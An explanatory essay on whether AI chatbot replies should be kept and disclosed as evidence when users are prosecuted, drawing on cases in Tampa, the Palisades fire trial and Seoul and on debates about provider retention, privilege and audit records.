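# Should an AI model's own replies be preserved as evidence when its users are prosecuted?

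## What a chatbot log contains and how it reaches a court

When a person types a prompt into an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, the model returns a reply, and the provider (the company that runs the service) usually stores both in a log. Police and prosecutors have begun to use these logs as evidence against the people who typed the prompts. Most of the publicly known cases are in the United States. Police and prosecutors often quote the prompts at length, but they may quote only part of the replies, summarize them briefly or leave them out. A provider may also delete a reply before anyone asks for it. People therefore disagree about whether someone should have to preserve the replies, who should be able to obtain them, and when a court should hear them.

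The prosecution of Hisham Abugharbieh in Tampa, Florida, illustrates the difficulty. Prosecutors accuse him of murdering his roommate, Zamil Limon, and Limon's girlfriend, Nahida Bristy. Both were doctoral students at the University of South Florida, and they disappeared on April 16, 2026. Abugharbieh has pleaded not guilty and his trial is due to begin on November 3, 2027, according to WUSF's *Roommate accused in killing of two USF doctoral students pleads not guilty* (2026), so no jury has weighed the evidence.

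In April, prosecutors asked a judge to deny bond to the suspect in the deaths of USF students. Their motion listed prompts that investigators had found on his phone, and the list appears in Court TV's *Suspect in USF students’ deaths asked Chat GPT for advice* (2026). On April 13, three days before the disappearance, he asked what happens if someone puts a human in a black garbage bag and throws it in a dumpster. The prosecutors gave the reply in parentheses, "chat gpt answers that it sounds dangerous", then listed his next prompt, "how would they find out". The affidavit in the case, a sworn statement of the evidence, has the same sequence, as Levenson reported in *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*.

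Without the parenthesis, the man's question about a body is followed directly by one about detection. The parenthesis shows that he received some sort of warning before he typed the second prompt, so a prosecutor can argue that he had notice and carried on. The reply may well have also mentioned the people he meant by "they" in the second prompt, since the word refers to nobody in the first.

But the seven-word summary could describe several different replies. "Dangerous" would fit equally well whether ChatGPT took the question to be about a living person who might suffocate or about a crime. ChatGPT may also have asked whether someone needed help, or added information after the warning. "How would they find out" reads a little differently depending on which reply came before it.

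Journalists also changed the summary when they retold it. WUSF's *Affidavit reveals suspect's timeline, grisly details surrounding slayings of USF students* (2026) omits the warning and says only that the chatbot "provides an answer". The Associated Press's *Prosecutors say suspect in missing students' killings asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body* mentions the warning, but only after describing later prompts about a car's identification number and about keeping a gun without a license. Readers would naturally take the warning as a reply to the gun question, which the motion dates to April 15, two days after the warning. Both errors would have been harder to make with a verbatim copy of the reply.

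Court TV lists ten prompts but describes ChatGPT's reply to only one, about the garbage bag. Another prompt begins "So can I keep one at home legally", where "So" refers back to a reply that the list omits. One likely reason for the omissions is habit. Tampa Bay 28's *Court documents detail timeline and evidence in USF student double homicide case* quotes court papers that refer to "search histories" on the phone, and with a search engine, the query is most of what an investigator wants. In a chatbot conversation, however, each prompt may depend on the reply before it.

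The prosecutors themselves soon had a use for ChatGPT's replies. On April 29, the partnership announced in *State Attorney Suzy Lopez and Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier Announce Public Safety Partnership* (Office of the State Attorney, 13th Judicial Circuit, 2026) brought two state prosecutors into the case to examine the defendant's interactions with ChatGPT and whether OpenAI, which makes it, bears any legal responsibility. They cannot do this from the defendant's prompts alone.

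### What the log holds, and what lies behind a reply

A full log contains much more than the list in the motion. It has the prompts, in order and in the user's own words, and the replies, which can be pictures or video as well as text. Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom federal prosecutors charged with starting a fire that grew into the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, had asked ChatGPT for an image of people running from a fire, according to Levenson. The log can also include files that the user uploaded, such as photographs and documents. Exchanges are timestamped. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) reported in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, a Washington Post article, that police in Springfield, Missouri, used the times to place a student's prompts about smashed cars at around 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage. The provider also has account data, such as a name, an email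 address and payment details.

Michael Price, who directs litigation at the Fourth Amendment Center of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the Post that such a log can reveal a lot about the user because it contains "the whole prompt and the background you provided and the back and forth". Since the log records an exchange, an extract showing only one side of it is riskier than a list of searches without their results.

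Several things shape a reply without appearing in it. The model version matters because providers replace their models often, and a prompt that one version refused may draw information from the next. The system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that deploys the model, can make the same model stricter or more permissive, and the user usually doesn't see it. Memory of earlier chats can carry facts about the user into a new conversation, so a reply that looks odd on its own may rest on something he typed weeks before. Some models work towards the reply in intermediate text called a reasoning trace. The provider's software or staff may also put a moderation flag on an exchange that could be dangerous or break the rules. According to Waldvogel and De Vynck, OpenAI scans conversations with software and passes the worrying ones to human reviewers.

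For the garbage-bag exchange, the reply's text would show what the suspect read, but not why ChatGPT produced it or whether OpenAI's systems detected the exchange at the time. Any surviving records of that are held by OpenAI, not on the phone.

### Keeping, disclosing and admitting

Arguments about chatbot evidence often confuse three decisions. The first is whether to keep the reply. The second, made by whoever holds the reply, is whether to disclose it, meaning give it to the police, the prosecution, the defence or another party. The third, made by a judge, is whether to admit it, meaning let the judge or jury consider it as evidence. Different people make these decisions, at different times and for different reasons.

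OpenAI has separate rules for preserving a user's data and disclosing it. Its policy for government requests (OpenAI, 2026), which took effect on January 1, lets an officer ask the company to preserve the data for 90 days, and for 90 more on a further request. Without such a request, the company warns, the records may be lost in the ordinary course of business. To release what a user typed or received, OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent, except in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

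A chatbot log can exist without being available to the opposing side. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) compares two federal rulings from February 2026 on who could use existing logs. In Michigan, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti held that a person representing themselves in a civil case could withhold their ChatGPT queries and the replies, under the doctrine that protects material prepared for litigation. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff refused that protection to a criminal defendant, Bradley Heppner, who had discussed possible defence strategies with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

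Even after a chatbot log is disclosed, a court may never consider it. Rinderknecht's lawyer told Levenson that he had filed motions to exclude some of the ChatGPT evidence, which the government already had. Police also need not present everything they collect, so a reply can stay in an investigator's file without a judge ever ruling on it.

An objection to one of the three need not apply to the others. Somebody who worries about surveillance might accept a provider keeping replies temporarily, under strict limits on access. Somebody who thinks that replies prove little about guilt might still want them kept so that a judge can read them and decide how much they prove.

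### From the phone, the provider or the user

The most common source seems to be the user's own device. The Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, which draws on the Post's research, reports that many of the known transcripts came from users' devices. Police do not always need a warrant to search one. Officers suspected the Springfield student of damaging 17 cars, and he agreed to let them search his phone. They found prompts asking how much trouble he was in and whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty. "The short answer is that most people consent", Price told Waldvogel and De Vynck. In Tampa the police used search warrants, and the government also used a warrant to take Heppner's conversations with Claude from his devices.

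An officer who opens a chatbot app on a user's phone ordinarily sees prompts and replies on the same screen. If the affidavit includes only the prompts, someone most likely chose to copy only those. The phone is a limited source, however, because the user may have deleted the conversation and the screen shows little about how a reply was produced.

Police can also go to the provider. The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data came to light in Maine in October 2025, and ChatGPT's replies helped to identify the account. Homeland Security Investigations, part of the Department of Homeland Security, had been trying since 2019 to identify someone who ran dark-web forums with child sexual abuse material. The suspect told an undercover agent in a chat that he used ChatGPT, and shared some of his prompts and the replies, none of which had to do with the crime. According to Gizmodo's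 *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and one of the replies he shared was a comic poem in the style of Donald Trump.

The agents asked OpenAI for the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies. Riana Pfefferkorn, who writes on surveillance law for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, examined the warrant soon afterwards in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* and judged a false match highly unlikely on those terms. Many people might think of the same question about Sherlock Holmes, but a model composes each reply afresh and with some randomness, so two users will hardly ever receive the same long reply word for word, and the replies could therefore help identify the account.

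OpenAI answered with a spreadsheet whose contents are not public. According to heise's *Precedent*, the agents turned out not to need it, because the suspect had let slip enough about his life, including seven years in Germany, for them to identify him by other means. The case is therefore weak evidence that logs solve crimes, but better evidence about what a provider can find. If OpenAI could locate one account from a prompt and a reply, it could presumably list every account that matched a more common prompt, as Pfefferkorn (2026) argued in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*. OpenAI has not made public how far back such a search could reach or how much work it would take.

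In its report on government requests for the second half of 2025, OpenAI defines content data as material "such as text files input or output in connection with the use" of its services. "Output" includes the chatbot's replies, so a warrant can reach both sides of a conversation. But OpenAI promises to provide only the data specified in the warrant, so an officer who asks for "prompts" may get only the user's messages. The agents in Maine sought their warrant under the Stored Communications Act, the federal law on when providers must give up users' data. Pfefferkorn reads that law as covering both replies and prompts.

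A second provider, Elon Musk's company xAI, has received a similar warrant. In January 2026 the FBI obtained a man's conversations with xAI's chatbot, Grok, in a harassment case described in Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. The agent's affidavit quotes one of the prompts in full but only briefly describes the output, as about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who resembled someone the man knew. It makes sense to describe such videos rather than reproduce them. It is less clear why the Tampa motion treated a short text reply in much the same way.

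Sometimes the provider contacts the police without being asked. OpenAI's reviewers report a user when they find what the company calls "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In May 2026, after such a report, the FBI alerted police in Palm Beach County, Florida, to a man who had been telling ChatGPT since March that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August to charges based on his messages to her and to the chatbot, and received eight years of probation. Waldvogel and De Vynck's article describes what he typed in some detail but includes nothing about ChatGPT's replies over those two months. Whether the police hear about a user this way depends on the company's judgment. OpenAI had banned the account of the alleged attacker in the February 2026 mass killing at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, without telling the Canadian police, and its chief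 executive, Sam Altman, later apologized.

Finally, users can get their own logs. OpenAI lets them request a copy of their data through ChatGPT or a privacy portal. Its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 1,633,986 such requests worldwide in 2024, all but 534 of which the company completed at least in part. For a defendant, this may be the simplest way to restore a reply that the prosecution left out, if he can still access the account and has not deleted the chat. A user may also hand over more than he intended. In a Michigan lawsuit over a salesman who left for a rival firm, the salesman's lawyer volunteered a complete search of his client's devices to show openness. The former employer found that the salesman had asked ChatGPT whether deleted emails could be recovered, and used the exchange to argue that he had tampered with evidence.

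### How many requests and how many cases

Every six months, OpenAI publishes the number of government requests it has received. Only content requests, such as search warrants, can yield prompts and replies. Non-content requests are for names, payment records and similar information.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
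| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The latest row comes from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. In the second half of 2025, the company received 75 content requests and disclosed content from 84 accounts in response to 62 of them. The number of requests had nearly doubled in half a year and was about eleven times OpenAI's figure for late 2024. It is still very small compared with ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, a figure that *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) gave in March.

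These figures cover one company and one way of obtaining a log. They exclude logs found in a phone search, exported by a user, or demanded by the other side in a civil suit. OpenAI reports national security requests separately and only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025.

Waldvogel and De Vynck of The Washington Post searched public records and local news stories and found 12 court cases in two years in which someone had cited chatbot logs. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, correctly reported this as "at least" 12. The Post's reporters note that neither police nor civil parties have to present in court all the evidence they obtain. Cases not covered by the local press and warrants under seal are also easy to miss. The Maine warrant was sealed until shortly before journalists found it, and the warrant to xAI was still sealed when Pfefferkorn wrote about it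 in the spring of 2026.

OpenAI's disclosures also suggest that most of this material stays out of public view. OpenAI alone handed over content in response to 62 requests in six months, five times the number of cases that the Post found in two years. The two figures measure different things, since several requests can belong to one investigation and many investigations end without charges, but a gap that large is hard to explain if most of the material becomes public.

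The Post's dozen also includes civil suits, such as one in which a teenager's ChatGPT conversations came out when he sued social media companies, so the number of known prosecutions is even smaller. The Post counted cases in which a log came up at all, and neither its figure nor OpenAI's shows how often the court saw the replies as well as the prompts.

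## Four views of what should be kept

Few people have directly addressed whether anyone should keep a chatbot's replies. Most of what lawyers, officials and companies have said about it came up in arguments about something else, such as a warrant, an arson charge or a lawsuit over a death. Their remarks suggest four views. Some writers have argued at some length for one of these, that companies should keep as little as possible, though they disagree about the remedy. Nobody seems to have argued the other three in full, so this section reconstructs their premises from remarks, court filings and the actions of prosecutors and judges. The people named under a view might not accept every step of it.

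### The whole exchange

OpenAI, a law firm that advises on chatbot evidence and Florida's attorney general have each said something that supports keeping both halves of a conversation. Put together, the argument is roughly this:

1. A prompt often answers the reply before it.
2. Someone who reads the prompts alone, or a few chosen replies, can therefore mistake what the user meant.
3. A court that makes this mistake may be unfair to the accused or to the victims.
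4. Nobody can reliably recreate a lost reply, because the model composes each one afresh.

So whoever holds the log should keep the prompts and replies together whenever a prosecution may depend on them.

In the arson case against Rinderknecht, some of the prompts clearly answer ChatGPT's replies. At his first trial, in June 2026, jurors saw a transcript in which he asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tsunami, burning trees and people screaming and drowning. According to News Times' *ChatGPT pushed back on LA fire suspect’s vision of burning city* (2026), ChatGPT replied that OpenAI's content policy did not allow "the depiction of widespread suffering". "That's the reality," Rinderknecht answered. Without the refusal, a reader could not tell that he was complaining that ChatGPT would not draw the world as he saw it. In another prompt he swore at the chatbot and told it to "stick to what you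 said initially", which makes little sense without the earlier reply.

OpenAI has argued for context in its own defence. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company, it responded that their complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". In its court filing, OpenAI appealed to a "full reading of his chat history" and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). His parents said that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

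Both counts may be correct. A reply that urges someone to call a crisis line probably also mentions suicide, so one reply could appear in both totals. Only the text of the replies would show how many did. OpenAI had an interest in adding context that favoured it, but a grieving family or a criminal defendant can have just as strong an interest in what the other side left out. OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal, so a judge could read them without their becoming public.

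The law firm WSHB says that when a chat log is used as evidence, defence lawyers should examine, among other things, "context of use, relevant prompts, and output interpretation". Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, whose office is investigating OpenAI, said in MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026), "AI is not a silent tool. It answers the questions." His point gives victims a reason to want a reply kept if it helped someone commit a crime, even when the user's guilt is beyond doubt.

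A privacy lawyer might object that the first premise sets no limit on how much to keep. If a prompt can't be understood without the reply before it, that reply can't be understood without the prompt before it, and so on back to the user's first day on the service. *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the lead investigator in Rinderknecht's case went through more than 8,000 of his interactions with ChatGPT and said that Rinderknecht used it as a "diary". Preserving all the context could mean keeping a record of someone's inner life because of one alleged act.

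People who want the whole exchange kept could answer that most prompts depend on only a few earlier turns. If a user finishes discussing car registration and starts asking about cooking, a court needs only the turns that explain the disputed words. It's also possible to preserve 8,000 exchanges without letting anyone read more than a few dozen. This answer is less convincing if the chatbot's memory was switched on, since much older chats may then have shaped the reply.

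### The user's words alone

Hardly anyone argues in public that the replies are worthless. The view that prompts are enough is mostly visible in practice, in affidavits and motions that quote the user and skip or summarize the chatbot. The reasons behind it are probably these:

1. A criminal court tries a person for what he did and what he intended.
2. The prompts are his own words and can show his intent, whereas the replies are a machine's words.
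3. Prompts resemble search queries, which prosecutors have shown to juries for years.
4. Replies add a great deal of text and may distract the jury or prejudice it.

So the prompts are enough, and nobody needs to keep the replies for the sake of the trial.

Rinderknecht's lawyer, Steve Haney, argued the first premise in his opening statement. According to KEYT, he told jurors that his client's social views were irrelevant and that the question was "much narrower": "Can the government prove he set that fire on January 1, 2025?" Haney would have applied this to the prompts as well, but Judge Anne Hwang allowed them for a limited purpose. Luciano-Adams reports that she told jurors the ChatGPT records and internet searches were evidence of possible motive, state of mind or intent, not of the central arson claims. It's easier to see how a man's own words bear on his motive than how a chatbot's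 replies do.

One of Hwang's rulings comes close to the view that prompts are enough. After Haney argued that the images ChatGPT had generated would be "very, very prejudicial", Hwang barred the government from showing them to the jury but let prosecutors show the prompts that asked for them. There is some sense in this, because the user wrote the request but the model chose most of the details of the picture, and a picture of a burning city may affect jurors more than a sentence about one. But Hwang didn't exclude all of ChatGPT's replies, and the jurors also read its written refusals. She could treat the pictures and the refusals differently because both still existed.

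A user's own words can provoke a jury too. After the first jury deadlocked ten to two for acquittal, one juror said that the logs proved nothing and that she talked to ChatGPT all the time. TechSpot (2026) reported that she was "angry" that prosecutors had treated Rinderknecht's use of it as a character flaw. *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that a second jury convicted him on two counts in November. *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026) notes that jurors then cited his own testimony as key evidence, so it would be a mistake to credit the conviction to the chat logs.

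### How far a prompt resembles a search query

Much of the case for keeping only prompts rests on the comparison with search engines. Legal experts told Levenson that the law treats chat logs much as it treats Google searches. In Massachusetts, prosecutors showed jurors Brian Walshe's search for "10 ways to dispose of a dead body" before they convicted him of murdering his wife. Malkin mentions a New Jersey nurse, accused of murdering her husband, who had searched for "How to commit murder". Both queries can be understood without the results page.

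Search queries can still be ambiguous. In Karen Read's trials over the death of a Boston police officer in the snow, lawyers disputed what a witness meant by searching for how long it takes to die in the cold. Haney used the comparison with search queries to attack the chatbot evidence, complaining to Levenson that the government wanted jurors to "read a man's mind through a search bar".

Rinderknecht used both Google and ChatGPT, so his records allow a rough comparison. His Google history included the phrases "kill all the billionaires" and "fires burning against a wealthy city". He asked ChatGPT "Why am I so angry all the time?" and told it that the cost of living and his loneliness made him anxious. He would have had less reason to type that into a search engine, which would not have asked him anything or responded to what he said about himself. The journalist Miles Klee, whose article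 Malkin discusses, called chatbot records "a potential bonanza for law enforcement". Malkin adds that chatbots encourage users to put their thoughts into words and may affirm or build on their obsessions.

Some prompts are nevertheless much like searches. After calling 911 about the fire, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if a fire starts because of their cigarettes, and ChatGPT replied "Yes". Prosecutors believed that he had used a lighter and had asked the question to create an innocent explanation. Their theory depends on his having asked, and would be about as strong if ChatGPT had replied "No". Leaving out the reply therefore loses little of the evidence here, but almost all of it with "That's the reality".

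People who think the prompts are enough could accept this and say that prosecutors should quote a reply wherever a prompt needs one, as they did with the garbage-bag question in Tampa. That may be a reasonable rule for what to show a jury, but it has a problem as a rule for what to keep, because it is not always clear which prompts need a reply. Some prompts are obviously incomplete, like Rinderknecht's order to "stick to what you said initially", but others look complete and would read differently to someone who had seen the reply. To find those, someone has to compare the prompts with the replies, and the defence will want to check the comparison.

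### As little as possible

Privacy advocates are thinking mainly of the millions of users whom nobody will ever prosecute. Four people have made much of their case: Jennifer Lynch, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group; Pfefferkorn, who examined the Maine warrant; Altman, the head of OpenAI; and Nils Gilman, a historian who advises the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. The premises that they broadly share are:

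1. People confide in chatbots. EFF (2025) describes chat logs as holding "our most sensitive and revealing information".
2. Police and litigants will eventually ask for whatever a company stores. In Pfefferkorn's words, "if you keep it, they will come".
3. People who expect this will censor themselves. Gilman predicts "a massive chilling effect" in *Doctors, lawyers and priests keep secrets. Why not your chatbot?* (2025), an op-ed for The New York Times that The Salt Lake Tribune also ran.

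So companies should hold less of what people type and receive, or the law should keep it out of court.

The growth in government requests to OpenAI supports the second premise. Pfefferkorn predicted this growth when the latest count available to her was only 71 requests in half a year. Someone will demand some of the stored chats, but the chance that anyone will demand a particular user's chats is very small.

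The four disagree about the remedy. Commenting on the Maine warrant, Lynch said that OpenAI and other AI companies should think about how to "limit the amount of data they collect on their users". Her organisation, EFF, also wants companies to fight bulk demands in court, warn users before handing over their data and publish how many demands they receive. It asks lawmakers to minimize what companies collect, use, retain and disclose.

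The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) does not oppose all preservation. When a court made OpenAI keep millions of users' deleted chats for a copyright suit, EFF called "appropriately tailored orders to preserve evidence" common in litigation. It objected that the court had no reasonable basis to expect evidence from so many people's chats. An order to keep one murder suspect's chat log, including the AI's replies, would seem to meet EFF's standard.

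Pfefferkorn thought the Maine warrant properly limited because it described a single account in detail. She is more worried about "reverse" warrants, with which police would give the company a phrase and ask it to identify everyone who had typed it. She asks what technical changes would leave OpenAI unable to comply, and points out that Google stopped storing Android users' location history after police had sent it many reverse warrants. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, describes systems that could let a provider run a chatbot without seeing or retaining the readable conversation. A copy might remain on the user's phone, where police often find chats anyway, but the provider might then have no copy of its own to check against the phone's or to replace a chat the user had deleted.

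Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, says that conversations with an AI need the same level of protection as conversations with a doctor or a lawyer. Those are legally privileged, which means they can be kept out of court even when they would be useful evidence. His proposal would still let OpenAI store conversations. He would allow exceptions to the protection. Software would monitor for serious misuse, and the company might pass threats to someone's life, plans to harm others or a potential massive cyberattack to human reviewers. He does not say who would decide in court whether a conversation fell under an exception.

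In its own defense, OpenAI has asked for one user's chats to be read in full, while its chief executive has asked for a privilege that could keep other users' chats out of court. The two positions are compatible if the privilege belongs to the user and his family waives it by suing over the chats. But critics have noticed that an AI company has its own reasons to want a privilege.

Gilman's "A.I. interaction privilege" is more detailed. It would protect conversations in which someone seeks counsel or works through emotions. Users could mark a session as protected in the app, or claim the privilege later if the context supported it. A company would have to disclose a conversation if it reasonably believed the user was an immediate danger or had already caused harm. Altman says only that such material may go to reviewers. If someone had used the AI to plan or commit a crime, the other side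 could obtain the exchange under a judge's supervision. Gilman applied his rule to Rinderknecht's conversations with ChatGPT. He would not protect the cigarette question, which he considers equivalent to an internet search, but he would protect Rinderknecht's remark about how "amazing" it felt to burn a Bible, since it was neither a plan for a crime nor an imminent threat.

A judge who applied Gilman's rule would have to read the conversation, or rely on someone who had, to decide whether it was counselling or planning. The chatbot's questions and advice would help show which it was. So Gilman's privilege works best with a full record, and he could agree with much of the case for keeping the whole exchange. The replies would also need protection, since Roth and Wexler observe in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that Claude's answers to Bradley Heppner, the New York defendant,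 presumably revealed the gist of his prompts. Lynch's remedy conflicts more directly with the case for keeping the exchange, because a user can usually waive a privilege if the log helps him but can't recover a reply that nobody stored.

The Palisades trial shows how deletion can hurt a defendant, though the missing data was phone records. Investigators identified Rinderknecht partly from records of phones near the fire. They had no such records from Verizon, which keeps them for a limited time, and Haney suggested that investigators could have missed many other people in the area. The missing records gave Haney an argument, but also prevented him from pointing to anyone in particular. A user who says a chatbot reassured him would be in a similar position if the provider had deleted the reply.

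### The dispute over a privilege

Ira Robbins, a law professor at American University, rejects the idea that chatbots are confidants for the purposes of legal privilege. In *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins argues that existing privileges share four elements: a trusting human relationship, a duty of confidentiality that binds the listener, communication for a protected purpose, and a public benefit large enough to justify losing evidence. A lawyer can lose her licence for betraying a client, but a chatbot has no licence, and its provider can change the terms of service.

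Robbins also compares chatbots with diaries, which courts do not privilege merely because they are private. If chatbot conversations were privileged, someone who typed a confession into a chatbot would have more protection than someone who wrote the same words in a notebook. People could then hide incriminating material by routing it through a chatbot. He thinks a privilege would "chiefly insulate providers and their systems from scrutiny".

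Gilman replies that privileges change as people find new places to confide. The US Supreme Court recognized one for psychotherapy only in 1996. But Robbins says the Court acted then because nearly every state already had such a rule and clinicians agreed that treatment depended on confidentiality. Nobody has comparable evidence about chatbots, and users already tell them a great deal without any privilege.

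That last point is weaker than it looks. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and cybersecurity expert, told Levenson that suspects believe their chats will stay confidential. If most users believe the same, we can infer little from their current candour about how they would behave if they knew their chats might not stay confidential. Robbins seems right about the existing law, but the effect on users is still largely unknown.

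Although he wants courts to see more, his own remedy is fairly close to Lynch's. He favours short default retention, statutes that limit what providers may do with sensitive chats, and private review by a judge when a case needs it. Roth and Wexler take a position between his and Gilman's. They think existing protections for legal advice and trial preparation already cover some chats, and that courts should apply those protections before creating new ones. But they have no doubt that prompts about concealing a crime, such as those in the Florida students' case, should remain available as evidence.

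### More than the replies

Some of the people who want to know what a chatbot did would find even a perfect copy of the conversation insufficient. Nobody seems to have published their argument as a whole, but a lawsuit, criticism of AI companies' secrecy and the Florida prosecutors' interest in OpenAI's own responsibility suggest the following:

1. The model version, the system prompt and memories of earlier chats shape a reply without appearing in it.
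2. Without a record of them, nobody can tell why the system answered as it did.
3. Moderation flags show what the provider's systems detected, and when.
4. The provider holds most of these records, and the user usually can't see them.

So a provider that preserves replies for a case should preserve these records as well.

The Raine lawsuit shows why someone might want the flags kept. According to the parents' complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by their son. Someone reading the conversation could count these mentions but would not know that the company's software had detected them. Flags also influence whether companies refer users to the police. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* says that the criteria, volumes and error rates of these referrals are "almost entirely outside public view".

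Robbins also supports part of this argument. He opposes a privilege partly because "providers control the record", and he wants government agencies that use AI in public services to preserve audit trails. He asks this of agencies, but his reason, that outsiders need some way to check the system, also applies to consumer chatbots.

An engineer might doubt the second premise for the opposite reason. Even with every record, nobody may be able to explain why a large model produced one sentence rather than another, because the reply comes from an enormous calculation that includes some randomness. People who hold this view could settle for finding out how typical the reply was. If the provider still had the same version and instructions, a tester could enter the same conversation many times and count how often a similar reply came back. A reply that appeared nearly every time would reflect how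 the system normally behaved, while one that appeared once in a thousand attempts would look more like a fluke. This test would require a working copy of the old model, not just a record of its name.

The records would be weak evidence of what the user knew or intended, because he didn't see the flags or, in most cases, the system prompt. Their main use is in judging the company, which gives privacy advocates a further reason to worry. An article in Tech Policy Press warns that if every user's log can become relevant whenever someone sues an AI developer over its outputs, companies will preserve far more and no user can reasonably expect privacy. Preserving the records behind one defendant's replies would not require keeping other users' conversations, but a family trying to prove that a model had a general fault might well ask for them.

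### The questions that divide them

The dispute is partly factual, because people who would keep only the prompts assume that the replies add little evidence of the user's state of mind. If the replies can show something about guilt, courts must then settle the legal questions of whether a jury may hear text that no person wrote and when one side's use of part of a conversation lets the other side introduce the rest.

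A defendant can use the replies only if he can get them, so it also matters who can obtain the log and whether the defence has the same means as the police. Neither side can obtain replies the provider has already deleted. How long providers keep replies is a question of fact, but whether they should keep them longer depends on how one weighs the occasional trial against everyone else's privacy. Prosecutors and families have also begun to use replies against AI companies, and courts will have to decide what those companies are responsible for. The question of which records, beyond the words on the user's screen, would let someone judge afterwards what the AI did has not been settled either.

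## What replies can show about the user's guilt

A chatbot's reply shows what appeared on the user's screen. It can't show by itself what he thought or wanted, because he didn't write it. His next message may show whether he read the reply and how he understood it, and lawyers on both sides can base arguments on the reply and that message together.

How much a model's replies matter depends on what the prosecution has to prove. Serious crimes usually require both an act and a state of mind, such as knowing that a drug could kill or intending a death. Signs of planning help to prove intention. Causation, the link between an act and the harm, is seldom in doubt when one person has stabbed another, but it comes up if the accused says that a chatbot pushed him into it. After a conviction, the judge decides how much blame the offender deserves, and may consider facts that were no defence to the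 charge.

Replies fall roughly into four kinds: refusals to do what the user asked, warnings that something is dangerous or illegal, neutral answers that don't comment on what he might do with the information, and encouragement, which includes approving of his plan, reassuring him or urging him on. Many replies mix these, and lawyers often argue about the mixture.

### Pressing on after a warning

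A murder case in Seoul is the clearest example of what a model's warning can prove. On August 27, 2026, a district court sentenced Kim So-young, 20, to life imprisonment for murdering two men and injuring three others with drinks she had laced with sedatives. According to The Korea Times' *Woman sentenced to life imprisonment for killing 2 men with laced drinks* (2026), she said she had drugged the men to stop them touching her and had only meant to put them to sleep. The murder charges therefore depended largely on what she knew about the risk.

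In December 2025, one man lost consciousness after such a drink and recovered in hospital. In January, before meeting another man, Kim asked ChatGPT whether taking too many sleeping pills could kill a person. ChatGPT replied that "in the worst case, it could result in death", according to the judgment cited in Financial News' *Can taking too many sleeping pills kill you?* (2026). She also asked what sentence she might face for involuntary manslaughter or manslaughter by abandonment. That day she left the man unconscious in a motel, and he died.

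Kim's question alone would have shown that she had thought about whether someone could die. But people usually ask questions because they don't know the answer, and her lawyers could have argued that she never got one, or that ChatGPT had told her not to worry. That argument is hard to make with the reply in evidence. If ChatGPT had replied that such pills were almost never fatal, the same prompt would have supported her account.

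The court treated the conversations as key evidence of how she learned that the drugs could kill. It accepted that she may not have known this at first, but found that she learned it later from ChatGPT and other platforms. Dated replies are useful here because they let a court separate what someone knew in December from what she knew in January.

Knowing that someone may die is different from wanting him to die. Financial News' *Kim So-young Sentenced to Life Imprisonment in Drug-Linked Serial Murder Case* (2026) reports that the court found Kim had "conditional intent", which in Korean law means roughly that she foresaw a possible death, accepted that it might happen, and went ahead anyway. The warning is strong evidence that she foresaw it, but the court had to infer whether she accepted it from her conduct, such as leaving an unconscious man alone.

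Her question about the penalty for manslaughter suggests that she thought a death likely enough to look it up. But somebody who had set out to kill might have asked about murder instead, so the question also fits her claim that she didn't want anyone dead. Even if that claim is true, she could still have had conditional intent, which doesn't require wanting a death.

The December victim's collapse had already shown her that the drinks were dangerous, so ChatGPT was not her only source of knowledge. Both sides have appealed. The prosecutors, who had asked for the death penalty, dispute the court's findings of fact as well as the sentence, so a higher court may reconsider her exchange with ChatGPT.

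A warning is better evidence of the user's knowledge if the danger isn't obvious. Many people don't know how much of a sedative is lethal, but any adult knows that it is wrong to kill a roommate. The garbage-bag warning in the Tampa case therefore adds little evidence of knowledge, and is more useful as a sign of determination. If a chatbot attaches the same caution to every answer about medicine or tools, a regular user may stop reading it, and the defence could fairly say that the user learned nothing from seeing it again.

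In some cases, no reply could have made much difference to the question of guilt, because the user had already committed the crime. Ryan Schaefer, the Missouri student who pleaded guilty to damaging cars in Springfield, asked ChatGPT afterwards whether he would go to jail. He also told it, according to The Independent's *Teenager allegedly incriminates himself via conversation with AI chat bot*, that he "was smashing the windshields of random" cars. His prompts were a confession, and his phone's location data supported them. Above the Law (2025) quotes a police statement that puts the phone near the parking lot at 2:49 a.m. and near his apartment at 4:04.

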